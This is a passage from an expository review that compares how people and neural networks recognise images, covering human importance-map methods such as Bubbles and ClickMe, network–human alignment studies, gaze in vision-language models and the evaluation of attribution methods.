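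The 6 × 6 shuffle result is strong evidence that texture alone is not enough for ResNet-50, since each square keeps its surface pattern. It is weaker evidence that texture matters little, because the experiment did not suppress shape and texture equally. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape signal. A network that relies heavily on texture might still do well with half of it. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

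The choice of pictures may matter too. Burgert and colleagues selected mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Such pictures probably contain several good cues, so losing one would harm classification less than it would in a difficult picture.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistical properties are the same throughout, so even a crowd of bottles can count as one. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of small parts as shape. If a network recognises a dog from an eye and a patch of fur, regardless of their arrangement, it uses local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition, while by Geirhos and colleagues' definition it is at least not using the shape of the dog. In both experiments, people did better than a standard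 ResNet-50 when they had to combine information across the whole object.

A network's shape-bias score can also change without retraining, as OpenCLIP's did when Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images. The score therefore depends on the test images as well as the network, and it does not show which cue the network used in any one photograph.

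## Which parts of an image do people use, and do networks use the same ones?

Two networks can rely on shape to the same degree and still recognise a cat from different parts of its body. To compare those parts with the ones people use, researchers need human importance maps. Some methods for making these maps measure what people need to recognise an object, while others record where people look or which parts they consider important.

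| Method | What the participant does | What the map measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification image | Chooses an answer while random noise covers the stimulus | Need |
| Bubbles | Identifies a picture through randomly placed holes | Need |
| Eye tracking | Looks at a picture, with or without a task | Gaze |
| Clicktionary | Reveals parts of a picture to a person who must name the object | Opinion, checked against that person's answers |
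| ClickMe | Reveals parts of a picture to a network | Opinion, checked against the network's answers |

### Random noise and random holes

A classification image shows how random noise influences a person's answers. For example, an observer might see the same ambiguous letter on every trial, with a bottom bar so faint that it could be an E or an F, under fresh noise each time. When the noise happens to darken the place where the bar would be, the observer is slightly more likely to answer E. The estimate for pixel $i$ is the difference between two averages of the noise $n_i$:

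$$C_i = \bar n_i(\text{answer E}) - \bar n_i(\text{answer F})$$

Suppose the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers E if the sum exceeds a criterion. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two answers are equally common, the expected value is

$$C_i \approx 1.6\,\sigma\,\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

The classification image therefore recovers the observer's weights, apart from a constant factor. Its standard error after $N$ trials is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If 100 pixels matter equally, each has an expected value of 0.16$\sigma$, which is four standard errors after 2,500 trials. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues consider such methods impractical for everyday objects, which vary in shape, position and lighting, because the methods typically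 need thousands of trials per person.

Bubbles, a method from Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns, hides most of the picture instead of adding noise. The original masks were black with transparent circular openings in random places, according to *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*. The openings move from trial to trial, and the importance of region $i$ is the difference in accuracy between trials that show it and trials that hide it:

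$$B_i = P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ visible}) - P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ hidden})$$

Suppose people are right on 85 percent of the trials that show a dog's muzzle and 60 percent of those that hide it. With 500 trials of each kind, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/500 + 0.60 \times 0.40/500} = 0.027$, so the difference of 0.25 is about 9 standard errors. With only 20 trials of each kind, the standard error is 0.136, and the same difference is about 1.8 standard errors. In a map of 200 regions, about 13 would show a difference of at least 1.8 standard errors in either direction by chance, even if no region affected accuracy.

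The result also depends on how much of the picture the holes reveal, because Bubbles measures what people need when much of the picture is missing. For example, people might always recognise a face when they see at least one eye, and otherwise guess between two answers. If each eye is visible on 30 percent of trials, accuracy is 100 percent with the left eye visible and 65 percent with it hidden, a difference of 35 percentage points. If each eye is visible on 90 percent of trials, the difference falls to 5 points, and in the complete photograph covering one eye would not reduce accuracy.

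Because the method relies on right and wrong answers, it also works with observers who can't explain their choices. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition* trained rats to report which of two objects they saw by licking a left or right sensor, then used Bubbles to find the features the rats needed. RISE applies random masking to networks. For each region, it averages the network's score over the masks that leave the region visible, without subtracting the average for masks that hide it. The subtraction would not change the order of the regions as long as every region is visible equally often.

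Another version of Bubbles filters the picture instead of covering parts of it. *Strategy Shift Toward Lower Spatial Frequencies* used a different random filter on each trial to find which spatial frequencies raise a person's accuracy in recognising facial expressions. Like critical band masking, this method gives a complete tuning curve but doesn't show where in the picture people use those frequencies.

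### Gaze and guessing games

Eye trackers record where people point the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, and researchers blur the recorded positions to make a heatmap. They usually record gaze while people simply look at pictures, which makes it hard to connect a fixation with recognition, as Linsley and colleagues point out. People can also recognise things away from the fovea, and look at things they don't need for recognition.

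Linsley and colleagues developed the game Clicktionary as an alternative. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph 300 pixels wide and drags the mouse over the parts that should help the other player, the student, name the object. The student starts with a blank image and types guesses as squares of 18 × 18 pixels appear under the teacher's cursor, until a guess is correct. Each square has to be close to the previous one, so the teacher can't scatter them. Teams that need fewer squares score better. The human importance map is the number of squares covering each pixel, averaged over all teams.

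The maps were consistent across participants. Linsley and colleagues split the 46 participants in the first experiment into random halves and compared the two halves' maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels rather than their exact values. The average correlation was 0.88 in this experiment and 0.79 in a second experiment with 14 participants. The maps still depend on what the teachers believe will help. Teams that needed fewer squares also produced more concentrated maps.

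ClickMe replaces the student with VGG16, an older convolutional network, so that one person can play alone. In *Global-and-local attention networks for visual recognition*, Linsley, Scheibler and colleagues (2018) showed players each photograph with the object's name above it and asked them to paint the most informative parts. Players earned points if the right category entered the network's top five answers within seven seconds. In eight months, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or two to three per image. After blurring, two players' maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different images. The second figure is probably above zero because most objects are near the centre.

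The evidence suggests that players did not learn to choose the parts that help VGG16 instead of those that help people. The average player saw 380 images from a game with 1,000 categories, and the 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their games than in the first, succeeding in 53.6 percent of rounds in both. However, the network's answer determines when a round ends, so it can affect how much of the object players paint.

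Linsley and colleagues tested whether the regions painted by ClickMe players help people recognize what is in an image. They briefly showed pictures to 120 participants, who decided whether each contained an animal or a vehicle. One group saw regions from ClickMe, and the other saw regions from SALICON, a data set that uses people's mouse movements over an image as a substitute for gaze. Accuracy with ClickMe regions reached its maximum when 6 percent of the image's pixels were visible, but accuracy with SALICON regions was barely above chance at 9 percent. This is good evidence that players chose parts sufficient for recognition, and that regions which attract attention can be a poor guide to those parts.

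### The comparison of 84 networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to compare people with 84 networks (the paper's list of network types adds up to 85). These included convolutional networks, transformers, networks that learn without labels and networks trained to resist noise or attacks. For each network and image, the researchers calculated the plain gradient of the score and its rank correlation with the players' average map. They chose the gradient because it is quick to compute and has no settings to adjust for each network.

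They then divided the correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\rho(\text{human map}, \text{network map})}{0.66}$$

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest alignment at 38 percent, which corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.25. Alignment declined among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, classified 85.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly but had an alignment of 22 percent. BagNet33, which combines evidence from small patches of the image, had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63 percent.

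Fel and colleagues used the average of all the ClickMe maps as a baseline, which favours the centre whatever the picture shows. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that agreed better with the human maps than this average did. The others may have done no better partly because gradient maps are grainy, while the average map is smooth, as human maps tend to be.

The noise ceiling is higher than an alignment of 100 percent, because the average map of all players is more reliable than the map of half of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with the amount of data, a network that matched the true human map perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the measured one, which is an alignment of 135 percent. Relative to this ceiling, DenseNet121 reaches 28 percent rather than 38, but the order of the networks stays the same.

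### Recognition from partial images

People and a network may rely on the same regions of an image but use them differently. Fel and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who saw greyscale pictures of animals and vehicles for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 milliseconds to answer. Each picture showed between 1 and 100 percent of the region that Clicktionary players had marked, spreading outwards from the most important pixel on the Clicktionary map. Scrambled noise replaced the rest.

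The networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. Fel and colleagues divided each observer's accuracy by its accuracy on complete pictures and plotted the result against the percentage of the region visible. They then measured how closely each network's curve followed the human one. Again, the more accurate networks tended to match people less closely. BagNet33 matched them most closely, despite its low alignment on ClickMe.

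This test doesn't need an attribution map of the network, so its results can't be an artefact of the gradient. But a network can also fail on such pictures because scrambled noise is unlike anything in its training images, which may affect some networks more than others.

The two kinds of measurement agreed only partly. Across the ordinary networks, alignment with ClickMe maps correlated with similarity to the human accuracy curve at 0.51. Alignment with Clicktionary maps correlated with it at 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though the visible regions in the recognition test came from Clicktionary.

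### Training a network to match human maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to have more human-like gradients. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 \;+\; L_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first part measures the difference between the network's gradient map $g$ and the human map $\phi$. $P_i$ produces level $i$ of a pyramid, a series of progressively smaller and blurrier copies of a map. Comparing the maps at several levels allows for small errors in players' mouse movements. The function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The last part discourages large network weights $\theta_j$,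 and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the parts.

Suppose the human map of an image with four regions is (8, 4, 0, 0), and the network's is (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Standardising each map and setting negative values to zero gives (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1.71), and the distance between them is 2.3. Multiplying the network's whole map by ten would not change this distance. The loss falls only if the gradient becomes relatively stronger in the regions that people marked.

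The researchers trained four well-known networks in this way, adding the first part of the loss only for images with a ClickMe map. The alignment of ViT, a vision transformer, rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent on images it had not been trained on, and its classification accuracy was 4 percent better. EfficientNetB0's alignment also rose considerably, but its accuracy barely improved. These results support the argument in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) that training, rather than architecture, is the main obstacle to human-like strategies.

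The increase in alignment is partly expected, because the harmonizer optimises almost the same quantity that the alignment score measures. The recognition test is a more independent check, because the harmonized ViT was not trained on human decisions about partial images. Its accuracy curve was much closer to the human curve than the ordinary ViT's was, so harmonization changed the network's behaviour as well as its gradients.

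### Would another attribution method give the same ranking?

The comparison used the same gradient-based attribution method for every network, so a low alignment score could mean either that the network uses different regions from people or that the gradient misrepresents the regions it uses. Muzellec and colleagues found that changing the attribution method can alter maps more than retraining the network does, and results from the same research group show that the choice of method matters in this comparison too.

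In the Clicktionary experiments, Linsley and colleagues compared human maps with several attribution maps of VGG16. A map based on the network's sensitivity to individual pixels correlated at 0.03 with the human maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's score backwards through the layers to the pixels, produced a map that correlated at 0.33. The same network therefore appeared either unrelated or moderately similar to people, depending on the attribution method.

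In a second example, from the appendix to the 2022 paper, Fel and colleagues examined ViT using attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information from each patch reaches the output. The ordinary ViT had a correlation of 0.393 with ClickMe maps and the harmonized ViT 0.38, whereas the gradient had shown a very large difference between the two. If the values are raw correlations, as the wording suggests, the ordinary ViT's 0.393 is about twice its result with the gradient and well above DenseNet121's 0.25.

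Fel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harmonization changes how ViT combines information into a decision, but not where it directs attention. That is plausible, since the accuracy curve changed too. Their interpretation also implies that "alignment" can refer to at least two properties of a transformer, and that the 84-network comparison measured only one of them.

The researchers tested whether graininess explained the low scores by reducing the maps' resolution by a factor of 4 or 16. Alignment still declined among more accurate networks, and Fel repeats in his thesis that simple smoothing does not remove the decline. This answers only part of the objection, because smoothing can't correct a gradient that assigns no importance to a feature whose effect on the score has levelled off, and it doesn't show what a different method would find. The recognition test is a better answer,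 since the same decline appeared there without any attribution maps, although a different network was the most human-like in each test.

### More accurate networks since 2022

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks and used smoothed gradients. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 now had the highest alignment with human maps, at about 50 percent, and alignment dropped sharply among more accurate networks. The paper describes the 50 percent as a share of the variance in human maps. If it is a correlation, as the method suggests, the share of variance is only about 25 percent.

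An adversarially trained network's gradient is concentrated at low spatial frequencies. This makes its map smoother, which may help it match the smooth human maps. The high score could therefore reflect the map's smoothness as well as the regions the network uses. Adversarial training also changes the network itself, so the two explanations are hard to separate without another kind of test.

Linsley and colleagues also report a decline that doesn't depend on attribution. They used networks to predict the activity of nerve cells in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, then worsened as it rose further. They also acknowledge repeated findings that more accurate networks make decisions, and even errors, more like people's. A network's answers can evidently become more human-like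 while its internal activity or gradient maps become less so.

Researchers still use the ClickMe test, but they don't always compute the network's map in the same way. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the test to classifiers built on a pretrained image-compression network, and adapts the attribution map to exclude gradients through that network, which might otherwise have dominated the result. The adjustment is reasonable for these models, but it makes their scores harder to compare with those of the original 84 networks.

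### Attention and gaze in vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. As the model generates each word, attention weights determine how much information from each patch of the image enters a layer's calculation. Researchers often display these weights as a heatmap and compare it with human gaze. But the heatmap describes one step inside the model, and a patch with a high weight may have little effect on the final answer.

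Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four captioning models on the same data. Each model had an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either convolutional or a transformer, and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word. The study also included two much larger models, Molmo and Qwen3.5.

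The score is the rank correlation with each participant's gaze, as a percentage of the average correlation between two participants. That average was only 0.25 for scenes and 0.27 for people's attention. The table also gives scores statistically corrected for the tendency to look at the centre of the image.

| Map | Scene | Scene, corrected | People's attention | People's attention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
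| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Transformer encoder and decoder | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Average gaze on the other images | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of all people in the image | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

For scenes, the average gaze on other images did better than all four trained models, even though it contained no information about the image being tested. Marking everyone in the picture matched people's attention better than any model did. Molmo still did well after the correction for centre bias, so favouring the centre doesn't fully explain its agreement with people.

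The LSTM models scored high even though their attention differed greatly from human gaze. Their attention was almost uniform, covering the equivalent of 195 of the 196 image patches, while human gaze covered about 18 to 26. Rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so a model can score high with only a very slight preference for the right patches. For the transformer decoders and the two large models, Christian and colleagues reported the attention head (one of many parallel sets of weights) that agreed best with human gaze. They chose the head on different images from those used for scoring, which prevents an inflated score, but the result describes only that head, not the whole model.

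Another way to compare models with human gaze is to ask a model where it would look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 nearly 4,900 scenes and asked them to list every location they would examine, either to find an object or to remember the scene. Ten people had performed each task with the same scenes. The table shows the average correlation between the locations Qwen3-VL listed and human gaze.

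| Model's task | Human search, object present | Human free viewing, object present | Human search, object absent | Human free viewing, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The model's locations matched human gaze better when both had the same task. The results for absent objects are more informative than the others, because the model could not succeed by pointing at the object and had to rely on where an object such as a bottle is likely to be. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Neither model was designed to predict gaze.

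The listed locations are a prediction of human gaze, not an attribution map. A model may have learned where people look for bottles without relying on those places when it decides whether a bottle is present. The maps Zhang made from the models' attention weights also changed with the task, but they matched human gaze less well than the listed locations did. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) also tested gaze prediction rather than attribution. GPT-4o's predictions of where people would look had a correlation of 0.515 with their actual gaze.

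### Training models on human gaze

Other methods train attention weights to match gaze, much as the harmonizer trains gradients to match human importance maps. *ChartGaze* (2025) adds a penalty for differences between a model's attention and the gaze of people reading charts. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) uses a similar penalty and reports that, of the ten patches the model attended to most, the share within the region people looked at rose from 42 to 68 percent. Because the training directly rewards this agreement, the increase shows that the training worked, but not that the model now answers questions for human-like reasons.

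In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted only the attention weights of a ViT, using SALICON maps, which are made from mouse movements. Knights also trained a control model on the same maps paired with the wrong images. The model trained on correctly paired maps agreed better with the human maps than the control or the original did. It also came to favor small objects slightly over large ones, as people do, whereas the original favored large ones. Its attention became only a little more concentrated, closing about a tenth of the gap to people.

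Classification accuracy stayed the same, which Knights presents as an advantage. It could also mean that the redirected attention had little influence on the model's answers. A similar procedure failed with ResNet-50, lowering its accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 percent and reducing its agreement with the human maps. Knights attributes the difference to the transformer's separate attention mechanism. But the experiment used attention rollout for the ViT and Grad-CAM for ResNet-50, so both the architecture and the attribution method differed.

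Gaze can also serve as an input. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), researchers recorded the gaze of people remotely operating a two-armed robot, then trained a small network to predict it and mark the prediction with a crosshair in the robot's camera image. Across six tasks, the crosshair raised the average success rate from 26.3 to 56.0 percent, and the rate fell when the experimenters removed it after training. This is direct evidence that the robot's control network used the cue, which agreement between two heatmaps can't provide. In a task that involved intercepting a moving ball, *Gaze Prompts* reports that marking the ball's predicted future position worked much better than marking its current one. People also often looked at a location before they needed to act there, so a gaze map can show what a person will need next as well as what they are using now.

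## Which attribution methods agree best with human behaviour?

VGG16 looked either unrelated or moderately similar to people on the Clicktionary maps, depending on the attribution method. This dependence complicates comparisons between networks, but it also lets researchers compare attribution methods by checking which maps of the same network best match human data. One large experiment correlated attribution maps with maps of human behaviour. Another masked pictures according to attribution maps and tested whether the same pictures were hard for people and networks. Smaller benchmarks use outlines that people drew or records of their gaze. The method that best matches human data differs between studies.

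### Six maps of human behaviour

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) mapped human behaviour on each of 25 photographs in six ways. The table also shows how reliable each kind of map was and how well it correlated with a component shared by all six.

| Task | What participants did | Reliability | Correlation with shared component |
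|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rated how recognisable or informative each of 144 small patches was | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Change sensitivity | Judged whether a red dot on the picture had moved by 6 pixels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Spatial memory | Put a dot back where they remembered seeing it | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Free viewing | Looked at the picture | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Saliency search | Looked for conspicuous parts of the picture | 0.87 | 0.81 |
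| Object search | Looked for a named object | 0.92 | 0.73 |

In the spatial memory task, the place where one person put the dot became the next person's starting position, in a chain of 20 people. Small errors accumulated, so the dots drifted towards the landmarks that people use to remember positions. Langlois and colleagues ran 250 chains per photograph. The gaze data for the last three tasks came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

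The first three tasks account for 75 of the study's 79 experiments, with one experiment for each combination of task and photograph. Three more tested recognition of masked photographs, and one collected captions. The appendix to *Passive Attention* explains that the total of 7,810 participants counts completed online tasks, and the same person could complete several.

None of the six tasks measures which regions people need to recognise a picture. The patch ratings come closest, but they record people's opinions of the patches. The change-sensitivity and memory tasks measure how precisely people perceive or remember a position, and that precision may depend on whether an edge is nearby.

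To find what the six maps had in common, Langlois and colleagues used principal component analysis. It combines the maps into a weighted sum:

$$H(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, z_k(u)$$

Here $z_k(u)$ is the value of map $k$ at pixel $u$, rescaled so that each map has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights $w_k$ are those that let a single sum capture as much of the variation in the maps as possible. Langlois and colleagues then divided each gaze map's contribution by $\sqrt{3}$, because the three gaze maps were so similar that they would otherwise have dominated the result.

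The first component explained 53.3 percent of the variation, so almost half of the variation was specific to particular tasks. Spatial memory differed most from the rest. Its maps correlated with the gaze maps at only 0.14 to 0.17, while the gaze maps correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86.

### Guided backpropagation in first place

Langlois and colleagues applied six attribution methods to ten networks. Three were versions of guided backpropagation: the plain method, its product with the image, and its average over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad. The other three belonged to the Grad-CAM family, including Score-CAM and CAMERAS. Score-CAM doesn't need gradients because it weights each feature map by the network's score for the image masked with that map. CAMERAS combines results from several image sizes. The study also included four networks with built-in attention modules, which learn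 to produce a mask over the image or an intermediate layer.

Some methods produce grainier maps than others, so Langlois and colleagues blurred the maps from each combination of network and method by the amount that maximised their correlation with the human maps.

| Source of the maps | Average correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation methods | 0.51 |
| Built-in attention modules | 0.38 |
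| Grad-CAM family | 0.27 |

The highest correlation, 0.71, came from noise-averaged guided backpropagation on AlexNet, an early and comparatively simple convolutional network. Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, had the highest average, at 0.54, while the other types of network averaged between 0.25 and 0.42. The success of simple architectures, which Langlois and colleagues emphasise, therefore applies to the best result rather than the average.

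The kind of attribution method explained 35.9 percent of the variation in agreement with people, the network's architecture 25.3 percent and the training images 1.5 percent. Because architecture also mattered, a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another.

Built-in attention agreed less with people than guided backpropagation did on similar networks. For example, a ResNet-110 with an attention module scored 0.31, while noise-averaged guided backpropagation on an ordinary ResNet-110 scored 0.68. The attention module is based on class activation mapping, the technique behind Grad-CAM, which may be why its score is similar to those of the Grad-CAM family.

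The best attribution maps correlated more strongly with the shared component than with any single human map, where the highest correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. Combining six maps averages out some measurement noise, which would by itself raise the correlation. Langlois and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason for the difference, and the maps' reliabilities support them. Noise limits a map's correlation to the square root of its reliability, which is 0.79 for spatial memory and more than 0.93 for gaze.

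### What does the blur reward?

Choosing the blur to suit the human data could have inflated the scores. Langlois and colleagues checked this by using about half the photographs to choose the blur and the rest to test it. The best combination scored 0.71 on both sets, so the choice of blur did not inflate its score.

The procedure may still favour methods that produce fine maps, because blurring can make a map coarser but can't add detail. Blurring can bring every guided backpropagation map closer to the scale of the human maps, but it can't correct a Grad-CAM map that starts out too coarse.

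Blurring also turns a guided backpropagation map, which consists largely of edges, into a map of where edges are dense. People may look at such places, and remember positions near them, regardless of how a classifier uses the picture. Langlois and colleagues found that attribution maps predicted human behaviour just as well as two models designed to predict human attention. One of these, Graph-Based Visual Saliency, finds unusual regions using only contrast, brightness and the responses of simple edge filters. If a program that can't recognise objects predicts the human maps about as well as an attribution map does, a good prediction is weak evidence that the attribution map describes the classifier.

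This doubt applies especially to guided backpropagation, whose maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost identical in the test by Selvaraju and colleagues. Randomisation tests address the doubt more directly by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputing the map.

### Recognising masked photographs

Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the regions marked by an attribution map help people recognise a picture. They multiplied a greyscale version of each photograph by its blurred map, adjusted to leave about half the area visible. Control pictures used a randomly rotated mask from a different photograph. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose the best caption from a list.

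The result was expressed as $d'$, a measure of discrimination that accounts for a tendency to choose one caption too often:

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$Z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If people choose "car, street" on 84 percent of trials showing that scene and 16 percent of the others, $d'$ is about 2. Someone who chose the caption equally often in both cases would have a $d'$ of 0.

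The three experiments used attribution maps of AlexNet from noise-averaged guided backpropagation, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. In all three, people recognised photographs better with the correct mask than with a mask from another photograph. Among the correct masks, guided backpropagation gave the highest $d'$. So, at least for this network, the method whose maps were most like the human maps also revealed the regions most useful for recognition.

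The analysis excluded participants who got fewer than 15 percent of their ten trials right. These exclusions are unlikely to explain guided backpropagation's advantage, because they probably removed more poor results from the harder conditions, narrowing the differences between methods. The use of a mask from another photograph as the control is a greater limitation. It shows that the map has to fit the picture, but it doesn't distinguish an attribution map from a map of edge density, which would also fit.

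In the reverse experiment, networks classified photographs masked with the human maps. Their answers stayed closer to their original answers when the mask came from the same photograph than when it came from another, but the difference was statistically clear for only five of the 25 photographs. It was clearer with masks made from patch ratings and change-sensitivity maps than with masks made from gaze maps. This fits the earlier finding that the regions that attract attention can be a poor guide to the regions needed for recognition.

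### Do methods matter more than training runs?

*MAPS* (Muzellec et al., 2025) first measures how much the choice of attribution method matters. The researchers adapted 11 ImageNet-trained networks to ten categories, such as bear, chair and plane, then applied 12 attribution methods to 200 test photographs. The methods included the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and occlusion, along with noise-averaged versions of three of them.

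Maps made by different methods on the same network were reliably further apart than maps made by the same method on copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The paper compares these two distances for each photograph and gives a test statistic of 0. If that statistic is a sum of ranks, the distance between methods was larger for every photograph.

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two standardised maps. If the maps have $N$ values and a correlation of $r$, it equals

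$$\|a - b\| = \sqrt{2N(1 - r)}$$

The comparison thus depends only on how well the maps correlate value by value. Two maps that mark the same ear can correlate poorly if one is speckled and the other is smooth. Some of the variation between methods therefore comes from differences in graininess rather than in the regions they mark.

The estimate of variation between training runs may also be too low. Muzellec and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network. If the copies differed only in the starting values of that layer, they shared almost all their weights, so we would expect their maps to be similar. Networks trained independently from scratch could differ more. The result shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't establish how much compared with a complete retraining.

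### From a map to a behavioural score

Nobody can compute a gradient for a person, so Muzellec and colleagues needed a comparison that uses only answers. They developed it on pairs of networks, where they could check the result against the attribution maps. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each target network, they choose as its reference the network whose accuracy varies most similarly from one ordinary photograph to the next. For ResNet-50 this was VGG19, with a rank correlation of 0.74.
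2. They make explanation-masked images from the reference's attribution maps, ranking pixels by the size of the attribution regardless of its sign and leaving 1 to 50 percent of them visible.
3. They give the same masked images to both networks and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies, image by image.

A network's accuracy on an image is its average probability of choosing the right category over each of the nine others. Suppose the reference scores 95, 90, 80, 60 and 55 percent on five masked images, and the target scores 45, 50, 40, 30 and 35 percent. Their rank correlation is 0.8 because the images have a similar order of difficulty for both, even though the target is much less accurate on every image.

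Muzellec and colleagues then asked whether this behavioural score recovers the similarity between the two networks' attribution maps, which they call the ground truth. For each method, they computed the reference's and the target's maps of each photograph, $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_{\text{target}}$, and averaged this similarity over the photographs:

$$s = \frac{1}{\|A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{target}}\| + 10^{-8}}$$

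If the behavioural score works, methods that produce similar maps for the two networks should also lead to similar answers to the masked images. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the two measures across the 12 methods was 0.70. The correlation was also positive for most of the other networks.

These correlations are probably too high, because Muzellec and colleagues report the highest value for each network over all percentages of visible pixels. With 12 methods, a rank correlation between unrelated measures has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the highest of 12 independent correlations would average about 0.5 by chance. Results at neighbouring percentages are not independent, so the inflation is smaller than this, but 0.70 is still weaker evidence than it would be if the percentage had been fixed in advance.

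Noise Tunnel Saliency (SmoothGrad) had the highest behavioural score averaged over all pairs of networks, at 0.73, and deconvolution had the lowest, at 0.66. The other ten methods fell within this narrow range. Input times gradient and integrated gradients came just below SmoothGrad, and guided backpropagation was fifth. Occlusion and two other methods that remove or shuffle features were near the bottom.

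A separate comparison across networks and percentages confirmed that SmoothGrad did better than deconvolution. The order of the methods ranked between these two is much less certain. Each correlation used 80 images, so a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.82. Averaging over pairs narrows the interval, but by less than it would with independent data, because the pairs share images and networks.

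### Similar maps are not necessarily true maps

The larger problem with this "ground truth" is that two networks' maps can be similar without either being right. An edge detector would produce the same map of a photograph for every network, because it doesn't use the network at all. The distance between the maps would be 0 and their similarity $1/10^{-8}$, or 100 million, far higher than for any real attribution method. The edge detector would therefore be the best method by this standard, although its maps contain no information about what either network uses.

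The behavioural score doesn't rule this out. With every method, both networks receive the same masked images, and the score is high if the same images are difficult for both. Images showing only the strongest edges could also produce a high score. The check between networks therefore tests whether two measures of similarity agree, not whether the maps are faithful.

The formula may also be sensitive to the scale of the maps. Muzellec and colleagues standardised the maps when comparing methods with training runs, but their description of the ground truth doesn't mention this step. If they skipped it, dividing all the values of a method's maps by ten would make its similarity about ten times as high, even though the pattern was unchanged. They also compared the distance with two alternatives on 50 images. The correlation was 0.68 with a sum of absolute differences and 0.51 with LPIPS, a measure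 designed to reflect how different two images look to people. They describe the resulting rankings as nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.51.

### The test on people

For the human experiment, Muzellec and colleagues used 40 photographs that they had kept out of the comparisons between networks. The reference network was ConvNeXt, whose accuracies best matched those of humans. They used its maps from SmoothGrad and deconvolution, the best and worst methods in the earlier ranking, to make explanation-masked images, which they tested on 56 people.

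They compared these images with two alternatives. Object-only images removed everything outside a hand-drawn outline of the object. Bubbles images showed the regions that had helped people most in an earlier experiment with randomly placed holes. For each kind of image, the researchers measured people's accuracy and how consistent it was with their accuracy on the complete photographs. Consistency is again a correlation across images, so it is high if the photographs that are hard when masked are also hard when complete.

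| Images | Accuracy | Consistency with complete photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Bubbles, apparently with 20% of pixels visible | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad maps, lowest result at any percentage | 0.84 (5% visible) | 0.40 (10% visible) |

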